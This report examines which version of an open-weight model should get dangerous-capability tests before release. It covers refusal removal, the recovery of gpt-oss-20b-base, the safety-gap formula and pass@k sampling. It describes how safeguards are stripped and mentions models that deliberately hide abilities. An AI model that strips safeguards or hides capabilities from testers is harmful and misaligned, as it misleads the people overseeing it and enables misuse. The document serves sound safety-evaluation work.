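# Which version of an open-weight AI model should be tested before release

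## The released model and the versions an attacker can make from it

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, run it on their own machines and change it. Developers usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, especially in biology and cybersecurity. These tests leave a gap for open-weight models, because someone may later misuse a version that the developer did not test.

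People who download an open-weight model get its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network influences the next. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to improve the network's output. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at some point in training. A single project produces many checkpoints, and they can behave very differently.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it to be one by showing it examples of good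 answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well and penalises it for outputs that score badly. The model learns to follow instructions, reason at length, use tools such as a web browser and refuse harmful requests mainly in this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of data. Developers fine-tune models, and anyone else who has the weights can too.

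### What a release gives away for good

A company that hosts a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can filter dangerous requests and answers, watch for abuse, and close the accounts of people who try it. None of these protections apply to a model that users download and run themselves. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable them. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards built into its weights, chiefly its trained tendency to refuse.

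The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 after maliciously fine-tuning it in-house to estimate the worst case. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to withdraw those copies.

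Deleting the files quickly does not help much either. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model named WizardLM 2, realised they had skipped a required safety test, and took it down within hours. By then several people had copies, and the model soon spread widely online, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Hosting sites can still make a withdrawn model harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, though not to motivated ones. The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

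All this matters more because open-weight models are not far behind the leading closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year on prominent benchmarks. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

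### Four versions of one model

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test the checkpoint it plans to release, or it can first modify the model as an attacker might and test the result. Four versions come up repeatedly in the debate.

| Version | What it is | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | The exact checkpoint the developer publishes | Everything from pretraining and post-training, refusals included | Only the filters and monitoring of a hosted service |
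| Refusal-removed model | The released model, changed so that it no longer declines harmful requests | Knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, tool use | Refusals, and sometimes a little general quality |
| Recovered base model | The released model, retrained to behave roughly as its base model did | Much of the knowledge from pretraining | Refusals, along with much of the assistant's skill at following instructions, reasoning and using tools |
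| Capability-maximised model | A refusal-removed model with further training in a dangerous field | The skills of the refusal-removed model, plus whatever the new training adds | Refusals, and possibly some ability outside that field |

Developers often call a refusal-removed model "helpful-only". A model that has only had its hosted filters switched off is different, because it still refuses. The recovered base model is a reconstruction and may differ from the original checkpoint, which the developer may never have published. Retraining can leave traces of post-training or damage abilities the original base model had.

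A base model and a post-trained model can respond differently to the same harmless request. In January 2022, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by post-training its base model GPT-3. OpenAI gave both models the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT began a simple account of people going to the moon, while GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a sensible continuation for a system that predicts text, because the prompt could easily have come from a list of similar ones.

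A present-day released model would give the child-friendly explanation. Its refusal-removed version would probably give nearly the same one, since there was nothing to refuse; the two differ only on requests that the developer trained the model to decline. The capability-maximised version would probably give a similar explanation too, though perhaps a slightly worse one if its extra training had been narrow and clumsy. The recovered base model might well continue with more homework questions, and an evaluator would have to phrase the request differently to find out what it has learned about the moon. The base model has no refusals, but it is also the hardest of the four to use.

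Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at other tasks, and the size of the loss varies. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared several removal methods. On harmless questions, graders typically rated the answers of some altered models 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's, with a smaller loss in larger models. Other altered models answered about as well as before. An evaluator who removes refusals badly could therefore test a weaker model than a competent attacker would have.

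### "Cannot" and "will not"

A model that scores zero on a test of dangerous biology may lack the knowledge, or it may have declined every question. If it declined, the test measured its willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* puts the distinction into a small formula:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and accuracy is how often its answers are right. A hypothetical model that answers 2% of the requests with 70% accuracy scores 0.02 × 0.70, or 1.4%. If its compliance rises to 95% and its accuracy stays the same, it scores 66.5%, although it has learned nothing new. Removing safeguards had roughly this effect in the paper's experiments, raising compliance dramatically and preserving accuracy. If compliance is zero, the score is zero whatever the accuracy, and an evaluator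 has no answers from which to estimate accuracy.

Tests of closed models show the same thing when the developer compares the launch version with a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for its o3 and o4-mini reasoning models describes a test of long written answers about biological threats. The versions OpenAI intended to launch consistently refused all the operational planning steps, while the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category.

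SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a more recent case. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 with the hosted filters switched off. The launch candidate refused one biosecurity task, and with the filters off, that refusal must have come from the model itself. The version without refusals set a new high score on the same task. SecureBio added that the method it found would be inconvenient for a malicious actor in practice, and the score should not be read as a measure of real-world harm. The comparison is still very clear evidence that the launch candidate produced no result because it refused, not because it lacked the ability.

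Partial refusals also make scores hard to interpret. When SecureBio gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a molecular biology test, the model refused more than half of the questions but did better on the rest than any other model in the comparison. It may have been the strongest model, or the questions it answered may have been the easier ones, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

A closed model's refusals are at least an obstacle to misusing its abilities. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals quickly and cheaply, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The developer can therefore learn from the released model's refusals how it will respond to ordinary users, but very little about what an attacker could get from it.

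A low score from a model whose refusals have been removed is much better evidence of inability, but it is not proof. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further fine-tuning, longer attempts or different supporting software might reveal more capability.

### Two proposals that are easy to confuse

If post-training added refusals that hide a model's abilities, an obvious remedy is to undo the post-training and test the base model. In 2022 this would have seemed nearly sufficient. OpenAI wrote that year that its post-training could be thought of as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The post-training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. If the base model already has every dangerous ability, testing it covers the worst case, provided the evaluator can draw those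 abilities out.

That picture is now only partly right. Casper and colleagues still cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. But Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements in skill have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and they build agents that plan and use tools over many steps. Someone who wants help breaking into a computer network would want all of these improvements, and has no reason to give them up when they can remove only the refusals.

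Testing the recovered base model is different from testing the worst recoverable model. The recovered base model comes from one particular change to the weights, while the worst recoverable model is the most dangerous version an attacker could make within a stated budget. That might be a recovered base model, if post-training has suppressed an ability that removing refusals does not restore. It might also be a refusal-removed or capability-maximised model, or something no evaluator has thought to try. The worst recoverable model is the right one to worry about, but it is hard to test. Casper and colleagues list how to choose modifications for a worst-case estimate among the field's open problems.

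The question is whether a developer about to publish a set of weights should run its dangerous-capability tests on the released model, a recovered base model, or the most dangerous version that an attacker with a stated budget could make.

The worst case has no meaning without a stated limit on the attacker's budget, which covers money, computing power, data and expertise. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make a dangerous ability impossible to recover. By Bengio and colleagues' figures, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who can afford that does not need the download. A release saves other attackers much of that expense, though how much depends on the attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management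 Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that one well-equipped group can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else, so the poorest attacker is not always the right one to assume.

A dangerous test result also has to be compared with a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that is already free to download, the new release adds little risk, even if its score is alarming. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can each add an acceptably small risk but add a large one together, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

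## The attempt to turn gpt-oss-20b back into a base model

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both models reason step by step before they answer, and OpenAI did not release their base models. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, his attempt to turn the smaller model back into a base model.

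Morris first tried to get free-running text out of gpt-oss-20b with clever prompts, but this did not work (VentureBeat, 2025). A better idea came out of a conversation with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. If most of what a model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, and post-training mainly changed how the model uses it, then a very small further change might be enough to expose the old behaviour. Morris therefore trained the model on the pretraining task again, using ordinary web pages, but tightly limited how far the training could alter it.

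### What a low-rank update is

The limit came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a grid separately. LoRA freezes the original grid and adds to it the product of two much thinner ones:

W = W₀ + BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product is the same size as W₀. Training adjusts only B and A. The number r caps the rank of the update, which is roughly how many independent patterns of change it can contain.

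A matrix with four rows and four columns holds 16 numbers. With r = 1, B is a single column of four numbers and A is a single row of four, so training adjusts only eight numbers, but every row of the update must be a multiple of the same four numbers. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the matrix. The layers of the gpt-oss models pass along lists of 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt oss*. A square matrix of that width holds 8,294,400 weights, while an update with r = 10 has 2 × 2,880 × 10 = 57,600, or about 0.7% as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288.

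Morris applied such updates to a small part of gpt-oss-20b. The model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, which Morris published under the username jxm, lists 60,162,048 trainable parameters, about 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. Morris then added the updates to the original weights so that anyone could download and run the result like any other model.

The training used around 20,000 web documents and took four days on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 768 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2,300. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on the slightly older H100, and training gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. Morris's run therefore used roughly 0.4% as much chip time as the original training. Only a very small attacker budget would exclude it.

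The small scale of the retraining also makes the result more informative, because twenty thousand web pages cannot add much knowledge of the world to a model. If the retrained version produces information that the released one would not, that information was almost certainly already in the weights.

### How much survives post-training

Later research mostly supports the idea that post-training changes a model less than its effect on behaviour suggests. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the "effective rank" of their weight matrices, a measure of how many independent patterns the matrices really use, had hardly changed. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, since an overall measure can stay the same while particular facts disappear.

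In a later paper, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model with about 7.6 billion parameters at mathematics. Adjusting only 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, averaged over six sets of problems. So few numbers probably can't hold much new mathematics, so it is more likely that they switched on ability the model already had. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, because the model has to absorb the details of each example along with the useful part. Morris's training of gpt-oss-20b on web pages was also imitation of text, so it is not very surprising that it used 60 million parameters rather than 196.

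*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the internals of a base model and its post-trained version to find out why assistants agree with users' mistaken opinions. It found that post-training had amplified the components that carry the user's opinion and left those that retrieve the answer essentially unchanged. At least in that case, post-training changed how the model used its knowledge without removing it.

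Post-training does erase some knowledge, though, and a small update cannot bring it back. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting after post-training, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also reports moderate to high gains in mathematics and logic when developers trained base models to reason. An evaluator who moves a model back towards its base version risks losing those gains.

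### What came back and what did not

Morris's model produces free text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it continued with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru, the ounces in a pound and the largest desert, without answering the original one. Given "Why is the sky blue?", it began a chatty popular-science article. GPT-3 did much the same with the moon landing prompt.

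The model also became less likely to refuse requests. VentureBeat reported that it would give instructions that OpenAI's version withholds, including for building a weapon and planning illegal activities. Nobody checked whether those instructions were accurate.

Morris also tried six excerpts from copyrighted books and found that the model could reproduce three of them word for word. This is the most direct sign that material from pretraining had survived, and it fits earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and got it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles, which Cooper (2026) describes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper also explains that the standard for such claims is a match of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 37 words, because a shorter match may be a stock phrase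 or a leak from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds that evaluators need a comparison with similar text the model never saw, since capable models can score well just by copying from the prompt. Morris's test was quick and informal, and its result is only suggestive without the lengths of the matches or the released model's score on the same six excerpts.

The converted model retains some assistant behavior. When a prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant, it sometimes still replies as a polite chatbot. It can also still reason through problems if the user supplies the original chat format. The model card predicts that performance in this mode will be "somewhat degraded across the board", but gives no measurements.

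One plausible explanation is that post-training teaches a model how an assistant behaves and also trains it to treat almost any text as a conversation with that assistant. Morris's retraining may have removed that tendency but left most of what the model learned about how an assistant behaves. If so, gpt-oss-20b-base is a post-trained model that no longer treats text as a chat by default, which is not quite the same as a base model.

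### Recovering behaviour and recovering weights

After criticism from other researchers, Morris made the claim more precise, saying that the work had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights. A language model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Two models with different weights can have nearly the same distribution. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the error is, because measuring it requires the original base model.

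Recovering the weights themselves is a different problem, and researchers have solved it only in special cases. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) starts from several models, each made by adding a different low-rank update, a simple kind of change, to the weights of the same hidden original. With enough of these models, an algorithm can work out the part they share, which is the original weights. It doesn't need training data or have to run the models.

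For the language model Mistral-7B, the method needed 8 or 12 descendants, depending on the kind of fine-tuning, and could finish in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The recovered weights matched the originals with very high precision, and the recovered and original models wrote nearly the same text.

None of this would have helped Morris, who had only one post-trained checkpoint. Other people have since published many fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b, but those were made from gpt-oss-20b itself, which anyone can download, and not from its base model. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no foundation model whose developer had released several versions aligned with LoRA, and they thought fully fine-tuned models were probably the hardest case.

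Later work on recovering exact weights has mostly dealt with releases that developers scramble to protect them. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) broke one such scheme and recovered the hidden weights of Llama-2-13B in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes a newer protection scheme and tests it against attacks that include the method of Horwitz and colleagues. Neither paper undoes a developer's post-training.

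A few studies from 2026 show that a model can regain its original behaviour even when its weights do not return to their original values. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the weights of several models to suppress refusals, then trained the models further on ordinary data. The original behaviour came back completely in SOLAR-10.7B, although the training had not reversed the edit. In Llama-3-8B, more than half of the edit's effect survived. A retraining method that works on gpt-oss-20b may therefore work much better or worse on another model.

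*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how complete such a recovery can be. A later round of post-training cut one model's score on a test of finding answers in Indian-language texts from 50.4 to 17.7. Training the model to imitate its earlier checkpoint raised the score to 47.1, but its answers stayed longer than before. The paper concludes that "the recovery is not a restoration." Unlike Morris, the researchers had the earlier checkpoint to learn from and compare with.

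### When the developer publishes the base model anyway

Many open-weight models don't need their base model recovered, because developers typically publish it alongside the post-trained one, under the names "Base" and "Instruct". *Shadow-FT* (2025) uses such pairs from Alibaba's Qwen 3 series and Meta's Llama 3 series. The French company Mistral published the base version of Mistral-7B, so Horwitz and colleagues could check their result against it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a much larger base model, Kimi K2 Base, which LLM Stats' *GPT OSS 20B vs Kimi K2 Base* (2026) lists at one trillion parameters.

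In these cases the developer has also released the base model, so an attacker can simply download it. A developer that tests only the Instruct version leaves one of its own releases untested.

Publishing both versions may also give an attacker more than either one alone. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can remain compatible with the internal signals of the model they came from. Feeding those signals into the middle of the fine-tuned model can reverse behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, while its later layers still write the response. This requires access to the earlier model, which outsiders have for Qwen 3 but not for gpt-oss-20b. A budget for the worst recoverable model should therefore include any sibling checkpoints the developer has published.

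A developer that keeps its base model private doesn't need to reconstruct it for its own tests. OpenAI, for example, could run a dangerous-capability test on the original base model of gpt-oss-20b and get cleaner results than any reconstruction would give. A reconstruction is useful to outside evaluators who lack the original, and to a developer that wants to know how close an outsider could get to the original and at what cost.

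### The missing tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of gpt-oss-20b-base for dangerous capabilities, such as those in biology or cybersecurity, or a comparison of it with OpenAI's true base model. The existing outside scores are for ordinary tasks in Polish. CodeSOTA's *gpt-oss-20b-base* lists an average of 48.9% on a Polish leaderboard, with 85.6% on a reading comprehension test and 26.4% on a test of emotional understanding. These scores show that the model still works, but they are little evidence of whether it is more dangerous than the version OpenAI released.

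The case also doesn't show whether a base model can do more than its post-trained version, or how it compares with the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned before release. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data, so there may have been less of that knowledge to expose.

A useful test would put the same dangerous-capability questions to the released model, a refusal-removed version, Morris's version and the true base model, with prompts suited to each. The most important result would be anything Morris's version can do that the refusal-removed version cannot. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to try the method next on models such as Qwen's that follow instructions without lengthy reasoning. Researchers could measure the "some error" directly for any of the Qwen models whose base version Alibaba has published.

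## What base models can do that released models do not show

Testing a base model, whether the original or a reconstruction like gpt-oss-20b-base, is worth the extra trouble only if it can do something dangerous that the refusal-removed model cannot. Some researchers think post-training narrows what a model can do. Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and it depends heavily on how many attempts each model gets.

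### Success in at least one of k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

An invented example shows how much k can matter. On a test of 100 tasks, the base model has a 5% chance of solving each task per try. The post-trained model has a 50% chance per try on 60 of the tasks and never solves the other 40.

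| Tries per task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 56% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

With 64 tries, the base model misses a task only if every try fails, which has a probability of 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. By then, the post-trained model has almost certainly solved all 60 tasks it can solve, and more tries cannot help it with the rest. The base model overtakes the post-trained model at the 18th try.

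Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy estimate. Evaluators therefore usually run a larger number, n, count the c attempts that succeed, and calculate for each task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain only failures. If two of ten attempts succeed, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

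Pass@k means little on multiple-choice tests, which are common in dangerous-capability testing. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

GRPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the model learns from the difference in reward, but if all eight are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO can therefore reinforce only solutions that the model already sometimes finds, which is a reason to suspect that it cannot take a model far beyond what its base model can do.

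Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

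Their results for Qwen2.5-7B also show what happened as training went on. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 is easier.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

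Training nearly tripled the one-try score on Omni-MATH, while the score at 256 tries fell by about five points. On MATH500, however, all six training algorithms tested produced models that scored slightly above the base at 256 tries. The paper's claim that base models "consistently" overtake trained ones is therefore too strong for these figures. A safer conclusion is that the base model roughly catches up and sometimes pulls ahead.

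A model can also reach a correct final answer by luck, especially with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in the AIME, a US mathematics competition. In five of the six cases they could judge clearly, the base model had produced at least one sound solution.

Newer models show much the same pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. With one try per problem, the trained model scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 64 tries, the scores were 51.9% and 43.3%. With 256 tries, the two were about level, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

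One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. This is plausible because a model that improves on easier problems may occasionally begin to solve harder ones, giving the algorithm new solutions to reinforce. But in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, longer training lowered the score at 256 tries, so extra training is not enough by itself. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would overtake its base model.

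Some apparent counterexamples use too few attempts to be conclusive. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their starting versions, but it allowed only 16 attempts. The post-trained model in the invented example above is also still ahead at 16 attempts.

Post-training also often includes distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 performed much better than its base model however many attempts they allowed. A released model can therefore have abilities that its base model never had, even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning.

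### Better answers without more training

If a base model solves a hard problem once in 20 tries, better sampling might find the good answer sooner. Karan and Du (2025) developed a method for this, called power sampling, in *Reasoning with Sampling*. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. They found that a power of four worked best. If a model gives one answer a 40% chance and six others 10% each, a power of four raises the first answer's chance to about 98%.

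There are too many possible answers to list, so the method approximates the result. It writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep each new version. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing a single answer, but it doesn't require further training or a way to check whether answers are right.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH500, close to the 78.5% it reached after GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it rose from 32.9% to 57.3%, beating the GRPO version's 53.7%. Lowering the temperature, a common setting, makes a model favour likelier tokens. That alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, so much of the improvement did not need the new method. Karan and Du's largest gain was on HumanEval and came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is not a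 base model.

Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature and found a much smaller gain. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained version scored 84.4%. It gave no consistent benefit on the harder AIME problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify what the base model was missing. They let it write each solution but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token. This happened at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model used when checking its work, lowered accuracy. The base model could write most of a good solution, but it often went wrong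 at a few important points, and simple rules could not replace the trained model's choices there.

With 256 tries, this combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. This result is another reason to count published sibling checkpoints among an attacker's resources.

Sampling methods are also becoming more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to the original power sampling at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves compute by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain. An evaluator who tests a base model with one ordinary attempt per question will probably underestimate what an attacker with a modest budget could get from it.

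### Long tasks with tools

Repeated attempts help much less when a task has many steps. If a model has to make 20 correct decisions and gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. At 90% per decision, it will succeed about once in eight. A base model might be capable of every step and still have almost no chance of finishing the task.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in a model that could search a small collection of documents. Some questions required the model to use what it found in one search to decide on the next. With 64 attempts at each, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 such questions, and the model it started from solved 77. The two models differed on six questions, five of which only the trained model solved. The paper concludes that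 training expanded the model's abilities, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. With only one attempt, the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model. On mathematics without tools, the two models solved 84 problems each.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of task where the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. On a programming task with up to ten turns, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@8 from 56.8% to 66.5%. But with a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored 31.5% and the untrained one 42.8%.

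The training did not generally improve individual actions. When Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained versions of the smaller model in the same programming situations, the trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of them. But the trained version was much better at recovering from mistakes. Starting just after an error, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version. An evaluator who cuts a test short could therefore miss most of what this kind of training adds.

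Both studies started from models that had already gone through post-training. Zhai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3 models without the "Base" label. A true base model would probably do worse, since it would also have to follow the tools' format and stay on task for many turns.

### When many attempts help an attacker

An attacker benefits from a high pass@k only if they can recognise the successful attempt. In the invented example, the base model takes 20 tries on average to solve a task, while the post-trained model takes two for any task it can solve. If each check takes a minute, checking the base model's attempts takes 18 minutes longer on average, and the base model also solves 40 tasks that the post-trained model never will. If each check takes two weeks of laboratory work, checking takes 40 weeks on average for the base model and four for the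 post-trained model.

Many software exploits are easy to check. An attacker can try them on a private copy of the target program, and a computer can run thousands of trials without supervision. Yue and colleagues considered pass@k particularly reliable for programming for a similar reason, because a program almost never passes all of its automatic tests by luck. But someone breaking into a live network may get only a few chances before the defenders notice.

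Answers in biology are usually much harder to check. A wrong protocol can look as convincing as a right one, and telling them apart takes materials, equipment and skilled work. An attacker could ask the model many times and trust the most common answer, but that loses much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested a base model on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. It got 36.7% of the problems right at least once in 16 attempts, but its most common answer was right for only 16.7%. For the trained model, the figures were 40.0% and 26.7%.

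A test should therefore use a value of k that fits the attacker's budget and how hard it is to check answers. A large k makes sense for finding flaws in software that the attacker can run. For a biological protocol, pass@1 or the accuracy of the most common answer is usually closer to what an attacker would get.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability (compliance × accuracy) between a released model and the same model with its safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski et al.) measured it in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

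To measure accuracy, they used multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. They took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so they could score even a model inclined to refuse. To measure compliance, they used a separate set of openly harmful requests. The biology results below are for Llama models after a short fine-tuning run to remove refusals, and the last three columns are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

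| Llama 3 model | Accuracy as released | Compliance, before and after | Effective capability before | Effective capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2%, 58% | 1% | 33% | 32 points |
| 3B | 66% | 3%, 70% | 2% | 47% | 45 points |
| 8B | 73% | 0%, 73% | 0% | 53% | 53 points |
| 70B | 82% | 18%, 78% | 15% | 64% | 49 points |
| 405B | 85% | 3%, 80% | 3% | 68% | 65 points |

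The gap generally grows with model size. The 70B model is an exception because its released version already answered 18% of the harmful requests. Knowledge explains only part of the growth, since the fine-tuning also removed refusals more completely from the larger models.

The Qwen results show even more clearly why developers shouldn't test only the released model. As released, the smallest Qwen model answered most harmful requests and the largest refused most of them, so effective capability in biology fell from about 38% in the smallest to 18% in the largest. After fine-tuning, it rose from about 23% in the smallest to 77% in the largest. A developer who tested only the released models would have concluded that the larger one was safer.

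Developers can remove a model's refusals by accident. Fine-tuning the 405B Llama model on 1,000 examples with only safe answers raised its compliance with harmful biology requests from 3% to 77%.

These percentages are useful for comparing versions of a model, but not for estimating real-world danger. A model that complied with everything and guessed at random would score 25%. Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on the harmless questions, which the paper acknowledges may not be true.

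### Which version would show which danger

None of these experiments ran the same dangerous-capability test on a base model and its post-trained version. Dombrowski and colleagues compared post-trained models with and without refusals, while the reinforcement learning studies tested models on mathematics, ordinary programming, science questions, searches and games. Any conclusion about biology or hacking is therefore an extrapolation.

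For stored knowledge, the base model and the refusal-removed model should usually give similar results. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and removing refusals barely changed accuracy in the safety gap experiments. The refusal-removed model is easier to question, so it is the better one to test first. Testing the base model as well is useful for finding facts that post-training erased, or abilities that a model has learned to hide deliberately. Neither version is likely to contain much knowledge of material that the developer successfully filtered out of the pretraining data.

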